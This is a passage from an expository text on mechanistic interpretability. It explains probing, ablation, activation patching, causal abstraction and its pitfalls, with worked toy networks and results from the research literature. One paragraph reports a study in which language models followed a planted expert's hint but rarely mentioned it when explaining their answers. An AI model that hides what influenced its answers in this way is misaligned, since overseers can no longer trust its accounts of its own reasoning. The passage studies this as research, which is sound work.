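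An explanation needs more than a list of labelled neurons. Suppose a model answers "Denver" when someone asks for the capital of Colorado, and the Colorado neuron is active. The neuron may have helped to produce the answer, or it may only have kept track of the topic while other neurons supplied the city, and the label fits either case. Machamer and colleagues would say that the label names an entity but not its activity. To get even a sketch of a mechanism, researchers have to find which parts of the network use the neuron's output and what happens when that output changes. So far they have done this for fairly simple behaviour, such as recalling a fact, but not for a long argument or a decision to deceive someone.

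Neurons have one advantage over dictionary entries. They are real steps in the computation, because the network applies its simple rule to each one separately, whereas a dictionary's contents depend partly on a researcher's loss formula. But the atoms in Putnam's square peg were real too, and listing them was a poor way to explain why the peg got stuck. Much of the network's computation may depend on groups of neurons, and Cammarata himself includes the importance of such groups among the open questions.

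A dictionary entry needs more evidence. It should reappear when researchers change the dictionary's size or its random starting weights, and it should be absent from an untrained network. Even an entry that passes both tests might only reflect a pattern in the training text, as the merged entry for cats and pianos did. A researcher could test this by adding only the cat half of that entry to the network's activations, then only the piano half, and then both. The network uses the merged entry if some later neuron responds only to the pair, but not if the effect of adding both is just the sum of the separate effects.

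## Testing causes inside a network by changing its parts

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions. The explanation must concern the trained network itself, not the search tools and other software that a company builds around it. It must refer to things that exist in the network, not useful fictions. It must follow the causes step by step from input to output. It must also be falsifiable, so some possible result would count against it. A list of labelled neurons does not meet this definition. A scaling law also fails, however well it predicts, because it does not describe the steps between input and output. An account that always gives the network's answers can also fail if the network reaches them in another way.

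The paper adapts three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural. Someone must be able to read the property from the activations. Removing it must make the network do worse at its task. Replacing it with the wrong value must make the network treat the input as if it had that value, so that a singular noun gets a plural verb. Probes test the first condition, ablation the second, and activation patching the third. All three methods can mislead, which is easiest to see in networks small enough to work out by hand.

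### An unused copy

Take a network with one input, x, and two hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = x, output = 2h₁.

When x is 3, both units have activation 3 and the output is 6. A probe trained to recover x from h₂'s activation will do so perfectly. But like the barometer's needle, h₂ doesn't affect what it indicates. If we set h₂ to zero, the output is still 6, because nothing later in the network uses h₂. Setting h₁ to zero changes the output to 0.

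*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue many kinds of information in networks' activations, including grammatical categories and sentence length. Some of that information may not come from training. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, using the activations of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none beat the probes on the random copies by a statistically significant margin. A network with random weights still gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different activations, so a probe can learn which word is praise even though the network hasn't.

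Their test is simple to run. If B is the number of random networks, and k is how many of them score at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if training made no difference. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. In a second experiment, which used probes for parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed.

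The result depends on what the researcher randomises. In a third experiment, the team used probes to estimate the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations for their names. This time they kept the trained embedding table and randomised only the layers after it. Probing the embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and probing after the random layers gave about 0.38. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so those layers had learned something about geography, but much of the probe's success came from the trained embeddings.

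If a probe does better on a trained network than on every random network, it has detected something that training put there. But the network may not use it, since training could also produce a unit like h₂. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations.

### Removing a part

In an ablation experiment, the researcher sets the activation of one part of the network to zero and lets the later layers recompute. The researcher then compares a score, such as the probability of the right answer, with the score from a normal run on the same input.

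Zero is not always a neutral value. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 9 and 11, and the next unit subtracts 10 from it, giving a value between −1 and 1. Zeroing the first unit changes that value to −10, which is far outside the normal range, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Many researchers therefore replace the part's activation with its average instead. Here the average is 10, and using it removes the variation but keeps the constant that the next unit subtracts.

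Ablation gives the right answer for the unused copy. It goes wrong if we change the output of the toy network to

output = the larger of h₁ and h₂,

and use only positive inputs. When x is 3, the output is 3. Without h₁ it is still 3, because h₂ supplies it, and without h₂ it is 3 because h₁ does. A researcher who removes one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters, but removing both gives 0. The same case is a well-known problem for Lewis's first approximation to causation, which implies that neither unit causes the output.

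Removing parts in combination solves the problem here, but larger networks soon have too many combinations to test. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because an account that mentions only h₁ and one that mentions only h₂ both give the right output for every input. Méloux and colleagues prove for a nearly identical network that no rule treating the units alike can choose between two such accounts. They recommend reporting both accounts, or finding an experiment for which the two give different predictions.

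### Copying an activation from another run

Activation patching is one way to test whether part of a network causes a behavior. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores the activation of one part. They then run it on the second prompt, but replace that part's activation with the stored one and let the model recompute everything that comes after it. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

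Most patches change the answer only partly, so researchers need a scale. One that Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses is

recovery = (patched − unpatched) / (source − unpatched),

where each term is a score for one of the runs. Suppose the score is the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome". If it is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt and 2 after the patch, the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. Asiaee sets negative results to zero, which makes the statistics easier but hides any part that pushes the answer the other way.

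Patching can find the backup that ablation missed. Let x be 3, and copy h₂ from a run in which x was 5. The output becomes 5. The account that mentions only h₁ predicts 3, so it is wrong. Patching h₁ instead rules out the account that mentions only h₂. But the result depends on which run we copy from. If we copy h₂ from a run in which x was 1, the output is still 3, the larger of 3 and 1, and we miss the backup again.

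### A circuit for choosing a name

The best-known experiment of this kind uses a small grammatical task, in which GPT-2 small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit for this task, the subset of the network's parts that carries it out. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. They then measured the difference between the model's final scores for the two names. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

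The team worked backwards from the answer. For each attention head, they replaced its activation with the one from a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to the output. Three heads strongly pushed the answer towards the right name. These "name movers" attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. When the team calculated what these heads would do with other names, the copied name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

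Repeating the method one stage back showed why the name movers attend to Mary and not John. Four earlier heads steer them away from the repeated name, and those four depend on still earlier heads that detect the repetition and pass on its position. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left.

The team then removed all three name movers at once, and the score fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which had done little before, had started copying the name. The researchers suspect this results from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random so that it learns to work without them. These backup heads are a more awkward case than the toy network's second unit, because some of them start copying the name only when the name movers are missing.

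The finished circuit has 26 heads. To test it, the researchers replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences with three different names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the original score. In a harder test for missing parts, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether performance fell equally in both. It did for random choices of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst choice, the two scores differed by as much as 3.09, nearly as large as the original score of 3.56, so the full model evidently had other ways to do the task.

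The experiments also left out the layers of ordinary units. Removing any one of these layers except the first did little harm, but removing all except the first left the model unable to do the task. So the circuit explains only part of the mechanism, namely how the heads move names.

The circuit analysis did lead to a successful prediction. If the model works by discarding the repeated name, repeating Mary should make it choose John more often. The team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives her the drink. The model then preferred John in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, but the 99.3 per cent success rate on the original sentences did not reveal this weakness.

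Researchers still use the task to study GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent on it, whereas Wang and colleagues found that their model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The gap probably arises because Wang and colleagues compared only the two names and ignored every other word the model might produce. A circuit that explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" may therefore not explain why it sometimes prefers another word to both.

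### Replacing Texas with California

GPT-2 small was already old and modest in 2022. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released commercially in October 2024. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have done this in two steps, by identifying Texas as the state and then retrieving its capital, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

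The researchers first trained a substitute for the model's layers of ordinary units. It has 30 million features, which resemble the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. For a given prompt, a program draws a graph showing which features influenced the answer and how they influenced one another. In one such graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

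The graph describes the substitute, which reproduces the original model imperfectly, so the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it output answers that weren't capitals. They then took the California features from a prompt about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features, and the model output "Sacramento".

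This is strong evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate step about the state, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced Sacramento. But the graph does contain such a link, a direct connection from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. The experiment shows that changing the state can override this shortcut, but it doesn't rule out that the model sometimes relies on it.

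A similar experiment concerned rhyme. After a line that ended in "grab it", Claude wrote one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Changing the same features at other points had no effect, so the experiment showed where the planning happened as well as what Claude planned. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

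The researchers gained satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. Even in these, the graph covers a small part of what the model does. It also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so researchers can use it to trace information about Dallas but not to learn why a head attended to that word, which is the kind of thing Wang and colleagues' circuit explains.

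The interventions were also rather forceful. To suppress a feature, the researchers pushed it to a negative multiple of its normal value instead of just removing it. Such activations may never occur when the model runs normally, and the network's response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally behaves.

### A patch that works by another route

Makelov and colleagues found a clear case of this problem. Their toy network has three hidden units:

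h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output is always x, and it comes from h₃. The first unit is disconnected, since nothing uses it. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

Let x be 3, so that the activations are (3, 0, 3). Suppose a researcher suspects that the network stores x in the sum of the first two units, which always equals x. To test this, the researcher patches in the sum from a run in which x was 5, adding 1 to each of the two units to raise their sum from 3 to 5. The activations become (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The experiment seems to confirm that the network reads x from the first two units, although it never does. The disconnected unit supplied the information about x, and the patch moved some of it into the dormant unit, which then changed the output.

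The researcher can detect this mistake with a second patch, copying the first two activations in full from the run with x = 5. The activations become 5 and 0, and the output stays at 3. Patching a direction within a group of units should not normally change the output more than patching the whole group.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched for the direction that would best switch the model's answer when they patched it from a sentence with the names in the other order. They did this in one layer of ordinary units, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution, and in the residual stream, which all the layers share.

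| What they patched | Fall in the preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The whole layer of ordinary units | −8% |
| The best direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

A fall of more than 100 per cent means that, on average, the model came to score the wrong name higher than the right one. The direction in the layer of ordinary units looked important until the team removed the part of it that later parts of the network cannot use. The direction in the residual stream still had an effect of 127.5 per cent in a similar check, so patching can succeed.

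The layer leaves plenty of room for such illusions. It has 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. An automatic search for the most effective direction can combine one of these with a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues note that describing their toy network's hidden units in different coordinates can turn the misleading direction into the genuine one, so the distinction there is partly a matter of convention. In a real network, the equivalent change would mix up parts that the design keeps separate, so the distinction is much easier to defend.

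The finding also helps to explain a result that other researchers had noticed in model editing. Engineers can change a fact in a language model by adjusting the weights of one layer, even if that layer doesn't seem to store the fact. Like a patch, the edit can open a dormant route. The old fact may therefore still be in the model, which may not matter to an engineer who only wants a new answer but does matter to someone who wants to be sure the fact is gone.

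### What the experiments take for granted

In these cases the results were correct, but the inference from result to cause was wrong. That inference depends on identification assumptions, as it does in a drug trial. Lin and Liu list three for activation patching. The parts under study must include every route to the behaviour, the patch must not open a dormant route, and the score must measure the behaviour the claim is about. The backup heads violate the first assumption, and the patch in the layer of ordinary units violates the second. A good circuit score or a large patching effect does not test either assumption.

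Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers. None had a section setting out such assumptions, though six discussed some informally. Half the papers treated a measure of success, such as how much of the score a circuit keeps, as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true. A larger sample of 30 papers had no such section either.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Lin and Liu chose both samples deliberately, so the results can't show how common the practice is in the field. Only one person judged the first ten papers. For the sample of 30, the two judges saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the year, so they couldn't tell whether the body of a paper had a section on assumptions. They also agreed only 57 per cent of the time on how much a paper disclosed.

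Lin and Liu also unfairly say that Wang and colleagues never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways. Wang's team discovered the backup heads, devised a test for missing routes because of them, and reported that their circuit did badly on the hardest version of that test. They published most of the information a critic would need, but not under a heading that makes it quick to find.

Lin and Liu propose a remedy from economics, where authors who claim a causal effect usually state the assumptions behind it. Interpretability researchers would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and on what basis. In the main text, they would list their assumptions, test at least one or say what would refute it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate. A list of assumptions is most useful when it suggests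 an experiment. For example, a researcher who lists the assumption that no other part can take over for a removed one has a reason to test it by removing several parts at once.

### Controls and guarantees

Researchers can also compare interventions on a trained network with the same interventions on an untrained one. Méloux and colleagues cite studies that found plausible circuits in networks with random weights, and they suggest running the whole analysis on such networks before believing its result on a trained one. They call this basic comparison a low bar. When it is too easy to pass, researchers can randomise a single block of layers or use a copy of the network from partway through training.

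Some experiments need a more specific control. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. This raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. But three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases when explaining their answers. The study tested whether the models still used the expert's choice internally while writing the explanation.

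In one model, a direction in the activations identified the option that the expert had named with an R² of 0.95, and changing the activations along it altered the model's predictions more than changing them along a comparable random direction. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels for the expert's choice and fitted another direction by the same procedure. This direction carried no information about the choice, yet it reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from disturbing that part of the network in a certain way, which a comparison with a random direction would not have revealed. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment did not establish that the model used the information. The model could still have used it by a route that nobody tested.

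Chance is a separate problem. Researchers usually average the results of some number of patches and report a single figure, often after watching the results come in. Asiaee's method begins by stating which inputs and which interventions the average is supposed to cover. If the number of tests, n, is fixed in advance and each result lies between 0 and 1, then

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests are enough to put the estimate within ε of the true average with probability 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.05 and a probability of 95 per cent, that is 738 tests.

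A researcher who checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good cannot use this margin, because each check is another chance for the results to look good by luck. Asiaee provides wider margins that hold at every point in the experiment. In the simplest version, the margin after 738 tests is about 0.11 instead of 0.05. A more refined version, which accounts for how much the results vary, needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

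Researchers can also run more tests on cases where they expect trouble. Suppose medical questions make up 10 per cent of the inputs, but a researcher who suspects a weakness there raises their share of the tests to 40 per cent. Each medical result then gets a weight of 0.1/0.4, or one quarter, so that the average still describes the original mix. Asiaee applied the method to circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small and to simplified versions of an image classifier, and confirmed some high scores but found that some apparent differences between methods could be due to chance.

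These guarantees cover the average but not how to interpret it. In the toy network whose output is the larger of two copies of x, a researcher could establish with any desired level of confidence that zeroing h₂ has no effect, and also that copying h₂ from another randomly chosen input changes the output about half the time, when that input is larger. Asiaee's requirement to state the interventions at least makes clear that these are answers to different questions.

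## Matching a network to an algorithm when many algorithms fit

Wang and colleagues began with the attention heads of GPT-2 small and worked out what procedure the heads carry out together. Researchers can also start with a procedure and look for it inside the network, but they then need a standard for deciding whether they have found it. That standard must require more than a match between the network's answers and the procedure's, because different procedures can give the same answers, as in Marr's example of the cash register.

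Causal abstraction is a stricter standard. Under it, a network implements an algorithm if the two give the same output whenever we change an intermediate result in the algorithm and make the corresponding change in the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers.

### Adding three numbers

Suppose the network takes three digits, x, y and z, and always outputs their sum. It might add x and y first and then z, or y and z first and then x. The two algorithms give the same answer for each of the 1,000 possible inputs, so nobody can tell them apart by checking the sums.

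To match a network to an algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, a rule that matches each intermediate result in the algorithm to some part of the network and translates that part's activations into values. For example, they might hypothesize that a certain group of units holds x + y. To test this, they patch the group's activations from a run on a source input, (4, 5, 9), into a run on a base input, (1, 2, 3). When researchers make the same swap in the algorithm to see what the output should be, they usually call the experiment an interchange intervention.

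If the group holds x + y, the swap replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the group holds y + z, the swap replaces 2 + 3 with 5 + 9, and the output should be 1 + 14 = 15. The experiment can therefore distinguish two algorithms that give the same total for every input.

A single swap can still lead to the wrong conclusion. If the group held only z, the output would be 1 + 2 + 9, which is also 12. The choice of source matters too, because both orders of adding give 12 with (4, 5, 6), the source Geiger and colleagues use in their illustration.

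| What the group holds | Output with source (4, 5, 9) | Output with source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 15 | 12 |
| z | 12 | 9 |

The two swaps together distinguish these three possibilities. A complete test would cover all million pairs of base and source, but researchers usually test a random sample and report

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with matching outputs / all swaps.

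*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this score to measure how faithful an algorithm is to a network. A score of 100 per cent supports the algorithm only under the alignment map the researchers used. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) includes this qualification in its definition.

Networks can fail the test. In 2021 Geiger's team trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every" and "no". The one based on BERT got 88 per cent of new cases right, and the other, an older design, got 46 per cent. Parts of the BERT network responded to swaps roughly as a step-by-step logical algorithm would, but the team found no such structure in the older one.

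### Variables that cross neurons

That study looked for each variable in its own set of units, but a network may spread a variable over units that also hold other things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network has to decide whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units are

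h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) reaches that, with a sum of 1.88, so the network is always right.

Suppose a researcher thinks h₁ holds the first input. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). In the algorithm, swapping in the first input from the source makes both inputs true, so the output should be "true". In the network, the swap changes h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

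The algorithm is there, but the units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The researcher can undo the rotation with

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂,

which gives back the original inputs. Swapping y₁ and rotating the result back into the original units gives a sum of 1.88, and the network answers "true" as predicted.

A layer of a language model may have thousands of units, so nobody could guess the right rotation. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues propose, finds one by training the rotation while the network's weights stay fixed. For each swap, a program rotates the base and source activations, copies a chosen number of rotated coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation slightly to make the network more likely to produce the output that the algorithm predicts.

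The team tried this on a network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The search found a separate variable for each pair's comparison, with 100 per cent accuracy. A second network judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. Here a variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal", also scored 100 per cent. But the researchers could split this variable into two parts, one for each word. The perfect score alone did not show that the network had stored the two words side by side and had not yet compared them.

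### A map that does the arithmetic

Rotations are a narrow class of maps, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Allowing more maps would let researchers find variables that a rotation misses, but it creates a serious problem.

A network for the addition task could have a layer with two units. The first holds the final total, which the rest of the network outputs. The second holds the three digits joined into one number, and nothing uses it. The activations are (6, 123) for the base input and (18, 459) for the source input.

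Someone who wants to find y + z in this layer can use a map that subtracts the first digit of the second unit from the first unit. The activations become (5, 123) and (14, 459), so the first number is y + z in both cases. Swapping it gives (14, 123). To translate back, the map adds the first digit again, which gives (15, 123), and the network outputs 15, matching the algorithm's output. Someone who wants to find x + y can subtract the last digit instead. That gives (3, 123) and (9, 459), then (9, 123) after the swap and (12, 123) after translating back, and the network outputs 12. Both algorithms score 100 per cent on every possible swap, although the network had finished adding before this layer. In each case the map computed the partial sum. Copying the first unit without translation gives 18, the source's total.

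Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen very generally. If researchers may use any one-to-one map on each layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
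2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

The proof uses the same trick as the two-unit example. The second condition ensures that the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute any intermediate result from them. After a swap, the map has to translate a mixture of two runs back into activations. The third condition ensures that some activations make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the map can translate the mixture into those.

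The conditions are fairly mild. The team shows that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third can fail for a model with a very large vocabulary, although in practice language models seem able to produce nearly every word. But the theorem only shows that a suitable map exists, and that map may amount to an enormous table that nobody could learn from examples.

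### Perfect scores for untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether training could find such maps. They compared rotations with non-linear maps, which were small neural networks that could run in both directions.

One experiment tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on Wang and colleagues' task of choosing the right name. The algorithm had a single intermediate variable, which recorded whether the person acting in the second sentence was the first or the second one introduced. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm scored 100 per cent on untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. With rotations, it came close to 100 per cent only on a fully trained model.

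Non-linear maps scored over 80 per cent on untrained networks in the task of comparing two pairs of objects, where guessing would score about 50. In trained networks, rotations gave scores for the two comparisons that fell sharply in the third layer, so a researcher might conclude that the network had combined the comparisons by then. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect scores in all three layers, which removed the evidence for that conclusion.

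In the most telling experiment, the researchers chose each network's algorithm in advance. The task involved three comparisons, a, b and c, and the right answer was "(a and b) or (b and c)". A network can work out the two "ands" first and then combine them, or it can work out "a or c" first and then combine that with b, and both methods always give the same answer. The researchers trained some networks so that swaps in their second layer followed the first algorithm, trained others so that the swaps followed the second, and then tested both algorithms on every network.

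| Network trained to use | Map | Score for that algorithm | Score for its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a and b", "b and c" | Rotation | about 100% | about 75% |
| "a and b", "b and c" | Non-linear | about 100% | almost as high |
| "a or c", b | Rotation | about 100% | about 65% |
| "a or c", b | Non-linear | 100% | 100% |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, and the more powerful maps could not. This is good evidence for using rotations on networks like these, but the training method had placed each variable in its own set of units, which is the easiest case for a rotation.

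The non-linear maps did not always succeed. One algorithm for comparing pairs began by copying the first object, and its score stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps matched more than 99 per cent of them, but one trained on 1,280,000 never matched more than 55 per cent of its training swaps. Training can therefore fail to find a map that exists in theory. This limits the theorem's reach in practice, though researchers cannot tell in advance by how much.

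### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The same difficulty can arise without an elaborate map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build this from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

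The network was small enough for the team to try every circuit, and they found 85 that gave all the right answers on their own. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's units as logical steps, such as "and" and "or", that fitted the activations. They found 45,543 readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms and searching for places in the network where the effects of swaps matched the algorithm perfectly. They found 159 such places, with some for each algorithm.

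Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit interpretation. Networks trained on more logical tasks at once had fewer explanations, up to about four tasks, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

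Poincaré had argued that wherever one mechanical explanation is possible, infinitely many others are too, so rivals are no surprise. The size of the numbers is more striking, but they include explanations that need not conflict. Two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units. A network can contain the same computation twice, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest, and then both explanations would be partly right. The 45,543 interpretations also had to pass a weaker test than the 159 alignments. The researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, so it could pass even if the full network relied on other units. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss, and the researchers found them after trying only two of the 56 algorithms they had listed.

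The number of explanations that fit a network depends on when two explanations count as the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test for this doesn't require anyone to name the algorithm. They make variants of two networks by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then repeatedly check whether two variants of the same network have more similar activations than variants of different networks do. If the networks share an interpretation, this should happen only about half the time, which gives a score close to 1. If it always happens, the score is 0.

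To calibrate the test, they wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10, turned each into a transformer and made 100 variants of each. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted its entries. Pairs of different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting program and a counting program scored 0.01. On the name task, pairs of a GPT-2 model and a Pythia model averaged 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 for pairs within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. If the test is reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion.

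The test doesn't remove the underlying problem. Sun and Toneva relied on those earlier circuit studies to decide which parts were unimportant, so a mistake in a circuit could make the test's result wrong. They also compared activations by how well a linear transformation turns one set into the other, so the result could also be wrong if the two networks store a variable in different non-linear ways.

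### Living with several explanations

One response is to stop looking for a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities but make identical predictions, so physicists don't have to choose between them. An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour could likewise use any account that reliably predicts the effect of the change.

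This works if the accounts predict the same effects for any change the engineer might make. Two accounts of the "exclusive or" network can both describe its normal behaviour perfectly but predict different results if someone disables a particular unit. An engineer who plans to disable that unit has to find out which account is right.

A second response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. That excludes the digit-subtracting maps in the two-unit example, since no linear operation can extract the first digit of 123. But it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite research that found exceptions. Some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and some recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time, store sequences in a form that linear methods miss. Rotations can handle some curved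 arrangements, such as a circle, if the researcher swaps two coordinates together. Still, a low score with only rotations allowed means either that the algorithm is absent or that the network stores it in another form.

Linear maps can also produce false positives. Makelov and colleagues' misleading patch, which moved information from a disconnected unit into a dormant one, used a single linear direction. In the experiments on names, rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. Researchers debated the same problem with probes some years ago, because a sufficiently powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the network never computed. They proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never settled on one.

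A third response is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, the perfect scores on the untrained model disappeared. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100 per cent and the rotation scored reasonably well. This is their paper's most useful result for working researchers, because the test distinguishes a network that has learned something from one that has not, without requiring them to decide whether the map should be linear.

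The new inputs used to test a map must differ from the training inputs in a relevant way. The networks with known algorithms also matched the wrong algorithm on swaps that the map had not seen, because those swaps came from the same source as the training swaps. Some misleading maps work on every input. For example, subtracting the first digit from the total gives y + z for all 1,000 inputs, so a map that learned this rule from a few hundred of them would pass a test on the rest.

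### Ranking explanations by their virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with two research teams that studied small networks trained on group operations, such as finding the combined effect of two shuffles. Each team's explanation seemed valid, but the teams described inconsistent mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest choosing between such explanations by their virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

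They consider three virtues especially important for this choice. Simplicity is one. Another is fruitfulness, which is success in predicting data that were not available when someone devised the explanation. The last comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version, this means that no small edit to the explanation E would increase

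log P(data | E) − k(E),

where the first term measures how well E predicts the data and k(E) measures how complicated E is. An edit that adds a special case to rescue a failed prediction improves the first term, but it also makes E more complicated.

The formula gives a sensible result for the two-unit layer if k includes the map. "The first unit holds the total" needs no rule for extracting digits. "The layer holds y + z" and "the layer holds x + y" each need one, so both are more complicated than the first account, and they predict nothing extra. Researchers who count only the steps of the algorithm, and not the map, would miss this difference in complexity.

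Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure simplicity in interpretability. They distinguish the number of things an explanation refers to, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Suppose a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 dictionary entries uses 15 of them to describe an activation, and one with about a million entries uses 10. The second description uses fewer entries, but naming each one takes 20 bits instead of 10, so the names take 200 bits in total instead of 150.

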